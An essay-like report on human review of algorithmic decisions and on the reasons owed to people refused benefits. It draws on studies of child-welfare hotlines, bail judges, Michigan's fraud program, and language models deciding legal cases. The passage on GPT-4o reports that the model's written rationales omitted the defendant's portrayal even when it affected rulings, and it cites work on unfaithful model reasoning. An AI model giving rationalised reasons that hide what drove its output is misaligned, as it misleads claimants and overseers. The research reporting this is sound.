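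### The child-welfare hotline

The most encouraging field evidence comes from a technical fault in a program used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers there decide whether a call about possible child abuse or neglect warrants an investigation. From August 2016, the program gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the family's administrative records. It labelled the riskiest calls "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop them. The county later discovered that the program had been receiving wrong inputs, often because a database query returned zero for a record that existed. These errors made some scores too low and others too high.

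In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions, using data on 11,802 calls from before and after the workers began using the program. The workers investigated about 45 per cent of calls in both periods, but their choices matched the risk scores more closely once they had the program. They still noticed many of the scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. Social workers who visited the families whose scores were too low opened a case for more than half of them, compared with 15 per cent of the other families in that range.

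Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They dropped 34 per cent of all calls labelled mandatory and 43 per cent of those labelled mandatory by mistake, which is only modestly better than chance. Dropping a correctly labelled call was not always an error, since the family might have been investigated recently. For scores lower on the scale, overestimates made no clear difference to workers' decisions.

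The workers were well placed to catch this fault. They heard the call, could open the same records that the program had misread, and had learned to make these decisions before the program existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues count a score as wrong when it differs from what the program would have shown with the right inputs, so they found that people can recover information that a malfunction has lost. It is harder to tell whether the same workers would notice the mistakes the program makes when it runs as designed, because the repaired score would contain those mistakes too.

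### Judges who overrule a risk score

Bail judges know things that the program advising them does not, but most gain nothing from it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could overrule a program's recommendation to release or detain a defendant. The judges also saw details of the current charges and factors such as mental health, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, an NBER summary of the research. They overruled the program for 12 per cent of the low-risk defendants it would have released and 54 per cent of the high-risk defendants it would have detained.

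The researchers developed statistical methods to estimate the accuracy of the overrides despite the selective labels problem. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the program when they overruled it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the program on both accuracy and fairness.

The average therefore obscures a minority whose overrides are useful. A court system would need the researchers' methods to identify these people. It might then let them overrule the program freely and ask the others to give a specific reason when they do.

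### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan built MIDAS, its unemployment-fraud program, after the recession had left the state's unemployment agency owing the federal government $3.8 billion (University of Michigan, 2024) and the state auditor had found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. MIDAS accused people who didn't answer its questionnaire and treated certain multiple-choice answers as fraud, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), which summarizes a lawsuit over the program.

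The penalty was four times the disputed sum, the highest in the country according to Government Technology. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the fund that received penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. In August 2015 the agency stopped letting the program issue fraud findings by itself.

The figure of 93 per cent comes from the first official review, which became public in December 2016. It covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017), and these were cases that the computer had decided alone. The state then widened the review to every fraud penalty from October 2013 to August 2015 that the claimant had not appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results:

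| How the agency made the finding | Cases | Share reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The usual comparison is between 93 per cent and 44 per cent, but the 93 comes from an early, partial count and the 44 from a complete one. Comparing 85 per cent with 44 per cent is fairer, and still appears to favour human review. It is hard to say how much the investigators corrected, though, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random, and the review covered only people who had received a penalty, which left out anyone an investigator had cleared.

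These percentages could result from investigators correcting most of the program's errors or none of them. Suppose the program sent investigators 1,000 accusations, of which 850 were wrong, the same proportion as in the group that the program decided alone. If the investigators upheld all 150 sound accusations, they must have cleared 732 of the 850 innocent people to leave an error rate of 44 per cent (118 wrong findings out of 268). But if the program sent them stronger cases, of which only 44 per cent were wrong, they could have confirmed every accusation and had the same error rate.

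Even without a comparison, the 44 per cent means that close to 10,000 fraud findings were wrong although an investigator had handled the case. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, explains the first 6,872 reversals among cases with staff involvement. In 72 per cent of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, lost her job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned $500 in each of the thirteen weeks, including those in which she said she had no work. An investigator who applied that method carefully would have confirmed the accusation. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the method.

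Another 15 per cent of the reversals came from new information the agency obtained by contacting the claimant. In the full review, most people whose fraud findings the state reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to deceive anyone. Intent is difficult to infer from an unanswered questionnaire, and a telephone call might have settled many of these cases.

The Associated Press reported that in January 2017 a federal judge ordered the state to stop collecting from people accused in this period until staff had reviewed each case, and that the governor signed a law banning fraud findings that no person had verified. The law requires a person to be involved, but people were already involved in the 22,589 cases in the second row of the table. The agency said that staff now also contact the claimant or employer if they need more information, which is probably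 the more useful change. Michigan's health department now uses an AI tool that helps employees read food-benefit cases line by line before payment, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026).

### Why people accept wrong outputs and reject right ones

De-Arteaga and colleagues describe two forms of automation bias in their review of earlier work. People make errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the program did not flag it, and errors of commission when they act on a wrong output even though other information contradicts it. Much of the early research concerned pilots in automated cockpits, who came to rely on the instruments' signals instead of staying watchful themselves. Complex tasks and time pressure make the bias worse, and it varies with people's experience and confidence in their own judgment.

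A high rate of agreement is weak evidence of automation bias, because people should agree with a program when it is right. Prison staff in Catalonia accept the risk level proposed by a program called RisCanvi 96.8 per cent of the time. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* suggests that the interface may encourage this, because staff press one button to confirm the program's assessment or another to modify it, without recording their own judgment.

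People may also follow a wrong answer because they know nothing that contradicts it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that when a language model gave answers without explanations or sources, participants agreed with 78 per cent of its wrong answers and only 67 per cent of its right ones. But the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, and the wrong answers looked more plausible. The easy questions in Gosciak and colleagues' experiment give clearer evidence that people follow wrong answers even when they know the right ones. Most caseworkers in the control group knew the answers, yet a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. Many of the caseworkers who saw it presumably knew the answers too, but followed the suggestion.

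People who trust a program more are less likely to correct its errors, and confidence in their own knowledge may not protect them. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people who searched for information with a chatbot. When the chatbot's first answer was wrong, participants who trusted it more were less likely to reach the right answer, as were those who rated themselves more familiar with the subject.

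Distrust produces the opposite error. In what psychologists call algorithm aversion, people stop using a program after seeing it make a mistake, even though it is still more accurate than they are. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have found this mostly in forecasting, where some errors are unavoidable, and that it weakens if people can adjust the result. But some of the caseworkers in Los Angeles saw only correct suggestions and still rejected many of them, so visible mistakes are not the only cause. Because they could not tell how good the chatbot was, they seem to have relied on a general willingness or reluctance to agree. People who had agreed more in the past were more likely to agree again, whatever the quality of the suggestions.

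If people override a program more readily for some groups than for others, they can add a bias that its recommendations did not contain. Albright (2023) studied bail decisions by judges who received recommendations in only some cases. Recommendations of leniency widened the gap between Black and White defendants with identical risk scores, because judges differed in how closely they followed them. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that Albright's earlier work on Kentucky found two sources for such a gap. Judges in whiter counties followed the program more, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. By contrast, the hotline workers' response to their program did not significantly change racial disparities.

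People who override an algorithm can also be blamed if they turn out to be wrong. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, a recommendation to release gives her some protection from blame. Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases, and argues that this was partly because they reduced the consequences of mistakes for the judge. Public pressure can also make judges follow recommendations to detain. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election become much more likely to follow these recommendations just before a contested election. Their behaviour returns to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants barely changes. In the bail courts, accountability to others therefore made judges follow the program more without improving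 the results, although earlier experiments had suggested that it reduces automation bias.

Lack of time discourages people from looking for errors at all. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists twenty minutes to check a program's marking of 82 student answers, or less than fifteen seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline marks or on the kinds of answer where the program seemed weak.

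Loss of skill is harder to document. People who stop making decisions themselves may forget how, and new staff may never learn. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that hotline workers hired after the program was introduced might be worse at spotting its faults than colleagues who had worked without it. Testing this would require following reviewers for years, far longer than a single session of thirty cases.

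### Conditions under which correction works

In these studies, people's most consistent advantage over the program is having information it lacks. The hotline workers had information from the call and the correct records, while Sele and Chugunova's participants had only the profile and made the forecasts worse. But the bail judges also had extra information, and nine in ten still did worse than the program when they overruled it. A defendant's history of mental illness, for example, helps only if the judge knows how much it changes the risk.

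People can learn from feedback when to override an algorithm. Feedback is where bail courts are weakest, because a judge who detains someone never finds out whether detention was necessary. Berger and colleagues caution that feedback helps only if it is accurate and prompt, and many institutions cannot provide that in their ordinary work. A benefits agency could investigate a sample of refusals and awards each month and tell each officer which of her overrides were right.

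Reviewers also need enough time to use what they know, and an agency can free up some of it by asking for their attention less often. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen had 1,096 people predict whether defendants would break the terms of their release. Participants made their own forecast first. In one group, a second program then showed them the risk score only when it was likely to improve on that forecast. This group saw the score in 37 per cent of cases and had an accuracy of 0.781, where 1 is perfect. Accuracy was 0.770 for people who always saw the score and 0.719 for people who never did. People accepted the selective advice 74 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent when the score was always shown.

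On that measure the risk program alone still did slightly better, at 0.801. But when the researchers used their knowledge of the outcomes to show the score only where it beat the person's forecast, people reached 0.825. The participants' own judgment could therefore improve the results, provided that someone could tell when to rely on it. People who saw the score selectively wrongly predicted violations less often than people who always saw it, but missed real ones more often.

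Finally, the reviewer needs authority and a reason to use it. Faas and colleagues adopt a standard from earlier theoretical work: an overseer is effective only if she can intervene, knows enough to see when she should, is in control of herself and is motivated to do the job. The hotline workers could drop a "mandatory" call if a supervisor agreed, and they did so in about a third of cases. Michigan's investigators handled individual accusations, but most of the errors in the interim count came from how the agency averaged wages. To correct those errors, someone would have needed the authority to change the method.

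## Reason-giving: what a justification is and why it is owed

Even if the benefits agency made no errors, it would refuse about 3,900 of its 10,000 claimants each year. What it should tell them depends on why they and the public need reasons.

### Four letters to one claimant

Take the claimant who scored 0.46, and suppose the benefit is for people with an income below $1,200 a month. She earns $600. In March she also sold an old car for $900, and the program counted the money as a monthly wage. The agency could write any of these things to her:

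- "Our program put the chance that you qualify at 46 per cent. What lowered it most was a payment of $900 in March, which the program treated as wages."
- "People qualify if their income is below $1,200 a month. We refuse a claim if our program finds it less likely than not that the claimant qualifies."
- "The limit reserves a small fund for people whose wages do not cover their rent. We rely on estimates because checking every claim by hand would delay everyone's first payment by two months."
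- "You did not send us your tenancy agreement."

The letter about the $900 gives the cause of the refusal, the letter about the limit gives the rule, and the letter about the fund justifies the rule. The letter about the tenancy agreement is a rationalisation. The agreement is missing, but the program never checked for one, and an officer noticed the gap afterwards and thought it was a convenient ground for refusal.

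Only the letter about the $900 shows the claimant the mistake, and she needs the rule to see why it matters. The defence of the rule lets her challenge the rule itself. She might accept the income limit but object that "less likely than not" is a harsh standard when a wrongful refusal costs her the rent. If she gets only the letter about the tenancy agreement, she will send in the agreement and the program will refuse her again.

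To justify refusing her, the agency would need a defensible rule and facts that show it applies to her. It has the rule, but her income was $600, so the rule does not apply. The agency can therefore explain the refusal completely but cannot justify it. If the refusal was reasonable on the evidence the agency had, that may excuse the agency, but it does not justify upholding the refusal once she produces the receipt for the car.

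Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, separates explaining a decision from justifying it, using two terms from the philosophy of science. The "context of discovery" is how someone came to a conclusion, and the "context of justification" is what supports it. A bank might tell a rejected borrower that being 55 contributed 40 per cent towards the rejection, or that it would have lent to him at 50. Both statements could be accurate, but neither gives a reason why the bank should be allowed to count his age against him. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, uses the term "justifying explanation" for an account that covers both how and why an act occurred and why it was permissible.

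Rationalisation is common even among judges, who are known for giving reasons. The legal scholar Schauer argues in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* that many judicial opinions, perhaps most, are not fully candid. They read as if the law had compelled the result, when the judge may have reached it out of mercy or a view about good policy. Such an opinion is still useful because other lawyers can test whether the law supports the result. A rationalisation can therefore justify an outcome without explaining how it was reached. If the agency's rules do require a tenancy agreement, even the officer's letter might pass that test, but it would still mislead the claimant about what she has to correct.

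### What reasons are for

Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025), in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, describe a "principle of motivation" in administrative law, which obliges an authority to state the legal grounds for its decision and how the relevant facts bear on them, so that the citizen can understand the decision and contest it. On this definition the agency owes the claimant the rule and the facts, but need not defend the income limit to her, presumably because the legislature has already debated it. The agency also has to keep a record of the rule and the facts. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) observes that nobody can contest a rule or an input that was never recorded, though a good record does not by itself give anyone a right to contest or a procedure for doing so.

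Having to give reasons may also discipline the person who decides. An officer who must write a reason has to find one, and if she finds only a score of 0.46, she may open the file. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) treats agencies and firms that make such decisions as agents of the public, which typically sees their outputs but not the judgments and compromises behind them. Reasons reveal some of these, provided they are true and somebody reads them. But an office can satisfy a duty to give reasons with a stock paragraph. *Reason-Giving in Court Practice*, a study of immigration cases in a French administrative court, concludes that the reasons courts give often do not match the democratic ideal that theorists have built on reason-giving.

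Reasons also bind the giver in later cases. Schauer explains that a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. If someone says he gives to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa, a friend may ask him to give to another charity that does the same. He must then donate or find a difference between the two. When a California court rejected a claim by the parent of a boy who had suffocated under a sand pile, it explained why sand piles in general do not count as an "attractive nuisance", and so committed itself to the same conclusion about all other sand piles. Schauer compares this commitment to a promise because people reasonably rely on what the court has said.

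Suppose an officer reverses the refusal of the claimant's claim and writes that a one-off payment is not income. The next claimant has just inherited $80,000 in one payment. The officer must pay him, distinguish his case or admit that she did not mean what she wrote. A narrower reason, such as that money from selling one's belongings is not income, would have avoided this problem but guided fewer people. Schauer thinks this loss of flexibility helps explain why legal decisions are often made without giving reasons. For example, trial judges rule on objections with a single word, and juries need not explain their verdicts.

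A commitment to consistency matters even when a program applies the same rule to every claim, because the agency can retrain the program. The new version may treat car sales differently without anyone announcing a change. If the agency gave a claimant a reason last year, this year's claimant can hold the agency to it.

### Why those who govern by algorithm owe explanations

Reasons can also show that whoever made the decision was entitled to make it. Lazar derives a duty of explanation from this point. His argument runs roughly as follows:

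1. People who use algorithms to settle, implement and enforce an institution's norms govern those subject to them.
2. Except where something extremely valuable is at stake, they may govern only by proper procedures and with proper authority, however good the results.
3. They meet those conditions only if reasonably competent members of the community can determine that they do.
4. The community can determine this only if those in power can explain their decisions.
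5. So people who govern by algorithm must be able to explain their decisions to the community.

The benefits agency governs the claimant. Lazar defines power as one-way control, and the agency can decide whether the claimant can pay her rent, while she has no comparable control over the agency. He adds that software concentrates power. For example, the head of the company behind COMPAS, a program that American courts use to assess defendants, could influence bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness.

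The demand that those in power follow proper procedures and have the authority to decide rests on the idea that any power of some people over others is in tension with individual liberty, social equality and collective self-determination. Good results show that the powerful used their power well, but not how they reached their decisions or who put them in charge.

Lazar's argument depends mainly on the claim that a community must be able to tell whether those who exercise power over it have the authority to do so. He argues that people who cannot tell whether others are treating them as equals do not have equal relations with them. He also compares authorising someone to giving consent. Uninformed consent is doubtful, and people can withdraw consent only if they know it is in force. In his example, a town secretly picks 1,000 residents at random to serve as litter constables and keeps no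 record. One of them tells you to pick up some litter. Since you cannot establish that she is a constable, he thinks the town has failed to give her authority over you.

The example does not fully support the conclusion, because a badge and a public register would solve the constable's problem without requiring her to give anyone a reason for her orders. Lazar has a separate argument for giving reasons. Officials act in the public's name, so the public shares responsibility for the values they act on, and a community that cannot know those values is less self-determining. He compares such a community to a person who follows a horoscope in everything and happens to do well. She governs her own life less than someone who makes the same choices and understands them.

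The duty, as he describes it, covers the rules a system applies, the data behind it, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the input would reverse the result, and who is responsible. In Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, a program sent thousands of people notices to repay benefits, and a class action revealed that it had averaged incomes when it should not have. Michigan's agency made a similar mistake with quarterly wages. In both places, an account of the rule was enough to expose the problem, without any analysis of the software's inner workings.

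One objection to requiring explanations is that a good justification should suffice, whatever actually produced the decision. Lazar replies that such a justification shows only that the outcome was acceptable, and that people may need explanations most when a decision was unjustified. Another objection is that human officials cannot reliably report their own motives either. Lazar answers that they can report the procedure, the evidence and the stated rationale, and that institutions using algorithms can do the same. This reply is fair, but it lowers the standard for an explanation, because a judge could report all of that and still have decided out of pity.

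Secrecy is sometimes necessary, for instance to stop people gaming a fraud check. Lazar suggests explaining such systems to the public's representatives. He can allow this because he thinks the powerful owe explanations primarily to the political community and only secondarily to the individual. But an agency could explain its system fully to a parliamentary committee and still give a refused claimant no explanation. Kate Vredenburgh's argument for an individual right to explanation, which Lazar regards as complementary to his own, is meant to fill that gap.

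Some companies may owe less justification than governments do. Lazar distinguishes three ways an organisation can act. An agency acts in the public's name, a platform acts on the public's behalf when the state leaves it to enforce copyright law, and most firms in a market act merely with the public's permission. He applies the full demands of justification to the first two. A firm in the third group must still show that it is authorised, but may not have to meet the same procedural standards. A bank that refuses a loan might therefore owe much less than an agency that refuses a benefit, even if the refusal does as much harm.

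In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Pamuk objects that Lazar's argument asks too little. She calls it "forensic" because it tests a system against established procedural standards. When Britain cancelled school-leaving exams during the pandemic, an algorithm set grades based partly on each school's past results. Almost 40 per cent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. Pamuk argues that the system met Lazar's criteria, since it was properly authorised, followed rules and did not discriminate on a legally protected ground. The public still thought it unfair because it favoured private schools, and two senior officials resigned. Lazar leaves room for this kind of protest, since he wants designers to make their value judgments public so that citizens can reject them. But Pamuk is right that following proper procedures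 would not have answered the public's objection.

### An always-right office and an answering one

Reasons are valuable partly because they improve accuracy, since a claimant who learns about the $900 can correct it. Two hypothetical benefits offices can help test whether reasons have any other value. One is always right but tells claimants only "paid" or "refused". The other gives reasons for every decision but is right only 97 per cent of the time, even after appeals. With 10,000 claims a year, the second office gets 300 wrong. If three-fifths of those are wrongful refusals, as at the agency, 180 people a year receive reasons but go without money they are entitled to.

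Those 180 people are the best argument for the silent office, which never mistakenly denies anyone what they are owed. If the rules are public and everyone knows the office is infallible, a refused claimant can infer from the refusal that she does not meet the conditions. The office also does well on the philosopher Joseph Raz's test, under which an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons that apply to them by following it than by relying on their own judgment. Patients seem to think this way about medicine, since many would take a drug that works better over one that doctors understand better.

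Lazar thinks the medical comparison proves too much, because it would equally excuse a wise dictator. He also points out that trials can verify that a drug works, that patients have reason to trust their doctors, and that doctors and patients usually want the same thing, whereas a welfare agency may be trying to save money. This second reply is weaker here, because the silent office in the thought experiment is accurate by assumption.

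A better defence of the answering office starts from the fact that the law does not always settle which decision is right. Suppose the legislature never decided whether money from selling a car counts as income. Both offices must then adopt an answer of their own. The silent office does so without telling anybody, but the answering office's letters reveal its choice, and voters who dislike it can press for a change. Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, argues that Raz's test does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate, and the silent office's private rule about cars is an example of what the test could miss. Claimants also need to plan. A woman thinking of selling her furniture next month can look up how the answering office treated the car, but she will find out how the silent office treats her sale only after she has made it.

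Reasons therefore have value beyond accuracy, but how much depends on how much judgment the standard leaves to officials. If the law defines exactly what counts as income and anyone can read it, the silent office, which is always right but gives no reasons, is hard to reject, because a letter explaining a wrong decision does little for someone who can't pay the rent as a result. If officials must judge whether a home is safe for a child, much of what people want to know is which considerations they counted and why, and calling the office "always right" assumes those questions are already settled.

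No real office is guaranteed to decide correctly, and when an office gives no reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it is right 97 per cent of the time or 70 per cent. Michigan's fraud-detection program ran for almost two years before the state stopped it from issuing findings on its own. An auditor could measure an office's accuracy, but she would need a record of the facts and rules behind each decision, which is most of what a letter of reasons contains.

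### Who can defend what

No single person can supply the whole justification for the claimant's refusal, because different people chose different parts of it.

| What needs defending | Who can defend it | What they need to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The $1,200 limit | The legislature | What the fund is for and what it can afford |
| The 50 per cent threshold | The agency's leaders | How bad each kind of error is |
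| The program's estimates | Its developers | How often they are wrong, and for whom |
| Counting the $900 as wages | Someone who has looked at the claim | What the payment was for |

A developer could say that nine in ten payments like this one turn out to be wages. That would defend a general practice of counting them, but it would not be evidence about the car. Someone has to examine the claim to say whether the practice suits it, though whether a program could do this is a separate question.

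Pamuk would put most of the effort into the general level. She lists five things that officials might justify: the result in one case, the decision rule, the measure that the system optimises, how designers trained it, and its effects across society. She concentrates on the last three because the link between a program's inputs and outputs may make no intuitive sense even to experts. She expects the officials who buy and use a system to justify it, and its designers to answer for certain choices. This approach suits the school grades case, because no letter to one student would have revealed that the system favoured private schools. But the claimant with the car could read an excellent public defence of the whole program and still not find out about the $900.

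*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes that an institution that cannot explain each decision should publish stable principles for the whole system, send short letters in plain language when the consequences are significant, and offer a second look. The second look should not replace justification because, as *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out, contesting a decision leaves the person affected to detect the error. If an agency has never shown that its estimates are reliable, relying on claimants to contest them would make claimants do the agency's checking.

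### When the easiest decision to defend is wrong

Writing reasons takes time that a reviewer could spend finding errors. If each of the agency's 4,000 refusals needs a letter that takes ten minutes to write, the letters take 667 hours, or a third of one officer's working year.

The conflict is harder when the outcome with the best evidence on paper is not the one most likely to be right. Suppose the claimant sold the car for cash and has no receipt. She sounds truthful on the telephone, and in the officer's experience about four in five people who tell such a story are honest. An officer who refuses the claim can cite a bank record and a published limit, while one who pays it can cite her belief in the claimant. Over 100 similar claims, refusing everyone would produce about 80 wrongful refusals and paying everyone about 20 wrongful awards, but the refusals would be better documented. An officer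 who expects a supervisor to read her reasons therefore has a motive to refuse.

The evidence that officials favor decisions that are easy to defend is indirect. The bail judges Albright studied became more lenient when a recommendation gave them some protection from blame, and Dutch caseworkers who used the Avola program may have had to justify in writing only the decisions that departed from it. Neither example separates this motive from others, such as saving effort or trusting the program.

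Because reasons are general, an officer may also be sure that a claimant deserves an exception but unable to state a reason that would not cover people who don't deserve one. Schauer notes that a court wary of committing itself may give a reason no broader than the case requires. A benefits officer who answers to a supervisor and has other claimants waiting may find it easier to refuse the exception.

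Sometimes a duty to give reasons has the opposite effect and leads the officer to look for the evidence she lacks. She might ask for the buyer's name and call him. Where no such evidence exists, the agency could let officers accept a credible account of any payment under $1,000, and defend that rule by its results. An officer who believes the claimant could then cite the rule, and the agency would be accountable for the one in five who lied. The agency could also have auditors investigate a sample of claims from scratch instead of grading the letters, so that 80 well-documented mistakes would count against the officer who made them.

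## Reasons supplied by people and reasons supplied by machines

A common argument for keeping a human in automated decisions is that agencies owe reasons to the people they refuse, and only people can give reasons. This argument draws on an old idea about courts. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that adjudication differs from other ways of settling disputes because the affected party can offer proofs and arguments for a decision in their favour. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) points out that, on this view, automated adjudication is a contradiction in terms if machines cannot respond to reasons.

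The argument has three premises:

1. Programs cannot give real reasons for their decisions.
2. People can give real reasons for theirs.
3. When a program has shaped a decision, a person's reasons can still be the reasons for it.

Calling a reason "real" could mean that it supports the outcome, that it led to the outcome, or that somebody takes responsibility for it and would change the outcome if it proved false.

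### A score, a signature and a paragraph

The third premise is the easiest to test. An officer at the benefits agency sees a score of 0.46, signs the refusal and then writes that the claimant's income is over the limit. She has not opened the bank statement. If the score had been 0.6, she would have signed an award and written that the income was under the limit. If the claimant had earned less but the score had still been 0.46, she would have refused. The score determined her decision, and she wrote the reason afterwards to fit it.

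*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the same problem in language models. Information in a question can reach the answer through the written reasoning, or it can bypass the reasoning, which then has no effect on the answer. The officer's paragraph likewise played no part in the refusal of the claim, so it is a rationalisation even if she believes it.

Her paragraph could still be a good justification. If the income really is over the limit, the refusal was right, whatever led to it. But this defence undermines the case for having her there, because a program could also write a sound justification. And if a justification must give the reasons that produced the decision, hers does not qualify.

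The officer can make her reasons count, even in refusals she agrees with, by looking for grounds in the file before she signs and declining to sign if there are none. She needs the same time, information and authority for this as for correcting errors. The score may still influence what she finds. Having just seen 0.46, she may expect to find a ground for refusal and so mistake the $900 from the car for wages. She would be sincere in giving that reason, even though part of it came from the program.

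Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, distinguishes understanding the reasons, evidence and trade-offs behind a government decision from knowing which official or institution is responsible for it. An officer who signs a decision without reading it tells the claimant only who is responsible. The agency could do that without her by naming the official who answers for the program.

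### The judges who did not mention sympathy

The second premise assumes that people know the reasons for their decisions and report them. Spamann and Klöhn tested this in 2016 with 31 American federal judges. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes their experiment and repeats it with language models. The judges decided an appeal adapted from a real war-crimes case. A trial court had convicted a military commander of aiding another army's crimes, and the legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards those crimes.

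The researchers gave some judges a precedent that supported the conviction and others one that supported reversing it. They also varied the defendant, who either regretted the war's violence and later worked for reconciliation, or ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The defendant's character had a significant effect on the rulings, although it had no obvious bearing on the legal question. The precedent had no significant effect. Among the judges whose precedent supported conviction, all those with the unsympathetic defendant upheld the conviction, compared with only 40 per cent of those with the sympathetic one.

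Each judge also wrote a paragraph of reasons. Most cited precedent, and none mentioned sympathy. Three of the 31 gave reasons that supported the opposite ruling.

The sample was small, the judges had only an hour, and Posner and Saran note that remorse could arguably be evidence of the defendant's state of mind at the time. The experiment also cannot identify which judges were swayed by sympathy. Each paragraph reads like ordinary legal reasoning, and sympathy's influence is visible only in a comparison of the groups, so a defendant who read the reasons in his own case could not have detected it.

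Posner and Saran partly defend the judges, since being able to depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome can be a strength. The sympathetic defendant may have deserved mercy, but if a judge shows mercy without saying so, the prosecution cannot reply and the next defendant cannot ask for the same treatment.

People also overestimate how well they understand human decisions. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable* (Young, 2022) describes experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues on decisions about criminal risk, medical scans and hiring. Participants said they understood how a human expert would decide better than how an algorithm would. Other participants, who first had to explain how the expert or the algorithm would decide, reported less understanding of both, especially of the human, and in some cases the difference between the two disappeared. The researchers think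 people project their own way of deciding onto other people.

### A language model decides the same appeal

Posner and Saran gave the war-crimes appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. They ran the model 100 times, 25 for each combination of precedent and defendant. They also had results from 91 students who decided the case in a follow-up by Spamann and Klöhn.

| | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
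| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasons cite precedent | 61% | 63% | 99% |
| Reasons cite the statute | 34% | 46% | 76% |
| Reasons mention policy | 16% | 63% | 0% |
| Reasons mention sympathy | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sympathy affected rulings | Yes | No | No |

None of GPT-4o's rationales contradicted its ruling. If a real reason is one that supports the outcome, the first premise is false, because the model gave such reasons more regularly than the judges did. Its rationales were also truthful in leaving out sympathy, which had no detectable effect on its rulings.

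Two variations cast doubt on whether the model's stated reasons explain its rulings. In one, Posner and Saran used the version with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent for conviction, and told GPT-4o to follow each of five legal philosophies. It upheld the conviction every time. Even as a "legal realist", who is supposed to let policy and morality affect the result, it only gave policy reasons for the same ruling. This is what one would expect if the model fitted its reasons to a fixed conclusion, although a ruling can also have several good arguments behind it. In the other variation, they asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar. This time the defendant's portrayal did affect its verdicts, but its rationales still never mentioned sympathy.

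The defendant's portrayal affected the rulings in four of eight runs with newer models that could read the full case file. In one of those four, the portrayal had the opposite effect from the one it had on the judges.

### True explanations that leave people refused

An agency may also use a language model to explain a decision that other software made by fixed rules, in which case researchers can work out the true grounds exactly. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family that applied for American public housing. Its assets were over the limit and it owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough to exclude it. A language model explained, correctly, that the family's assets exceeded $100,000. But if the family spent its savings and applied again, the housing authority would still refuse it because of the home.

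Arunkumar asks whether some change to the facts an explanation cites could reverse the refusal, without changing what the person is asking for. Suppose there are k independent grounds for refusal, and write each as the set of facts that produces it, R₁ to Rₖ. If C is the set of facts the explanation cites, it offers a way out only if

C contains at least one fact from every one of R₁, …, Rₖ.

For the family, R₁ is {assets} and R₂ is {home}. The explanation mentions only assets, so it misses R₂. One fact can be enough when it belongs to every ground. For example, if two rules exclude someone because she is a student, leaving her course would end both exclusions.

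Arunkumar collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models for refusals under seven sets of rules, which covered welfare benefits, student aid and access to computer systems. Under six of the seven, when a refusal had several grounds, an explanation that correctly cited only one almost never showed how to get the refusal reversed. For refusals chosen to have several grounds, leading commercial models showed how in 92 to 99 per cent of cases, compared with 23 to 70 per cent for small open models. The commercial models' average fell to 84 per cent when there were four or more grounds. Checking whether the cited reasons were true was no better than chance at identifying the explanations that showed how to get a refusal reversed.

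Offering a way out is also a lenient standard, because an explanation can meet it without saying what the facts should be changed to. For 13 of the models, Arunkumar took explanations addressed directly to the applicant and applied exactly the changes they proposed. These changes led to approval in 8 to 56 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

The share of cases in which a large open model offered a way to change the outcome fell from 97 per cent to 58 when it saw the request and the outcome but not the rules. On public housing, it fell from 100 per cent to 15. Three small models averaged 95 per cent when Arunkumar gave them a complete list of the grounds. Nobody gave human officials the same test, so these results don't show whether they would do better. But an officer who writes a paragraph under a program's score without knowing its grounds is also guessing, and she would probably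 write a better letter if the program listed them.

### Whether a program can be persuaded

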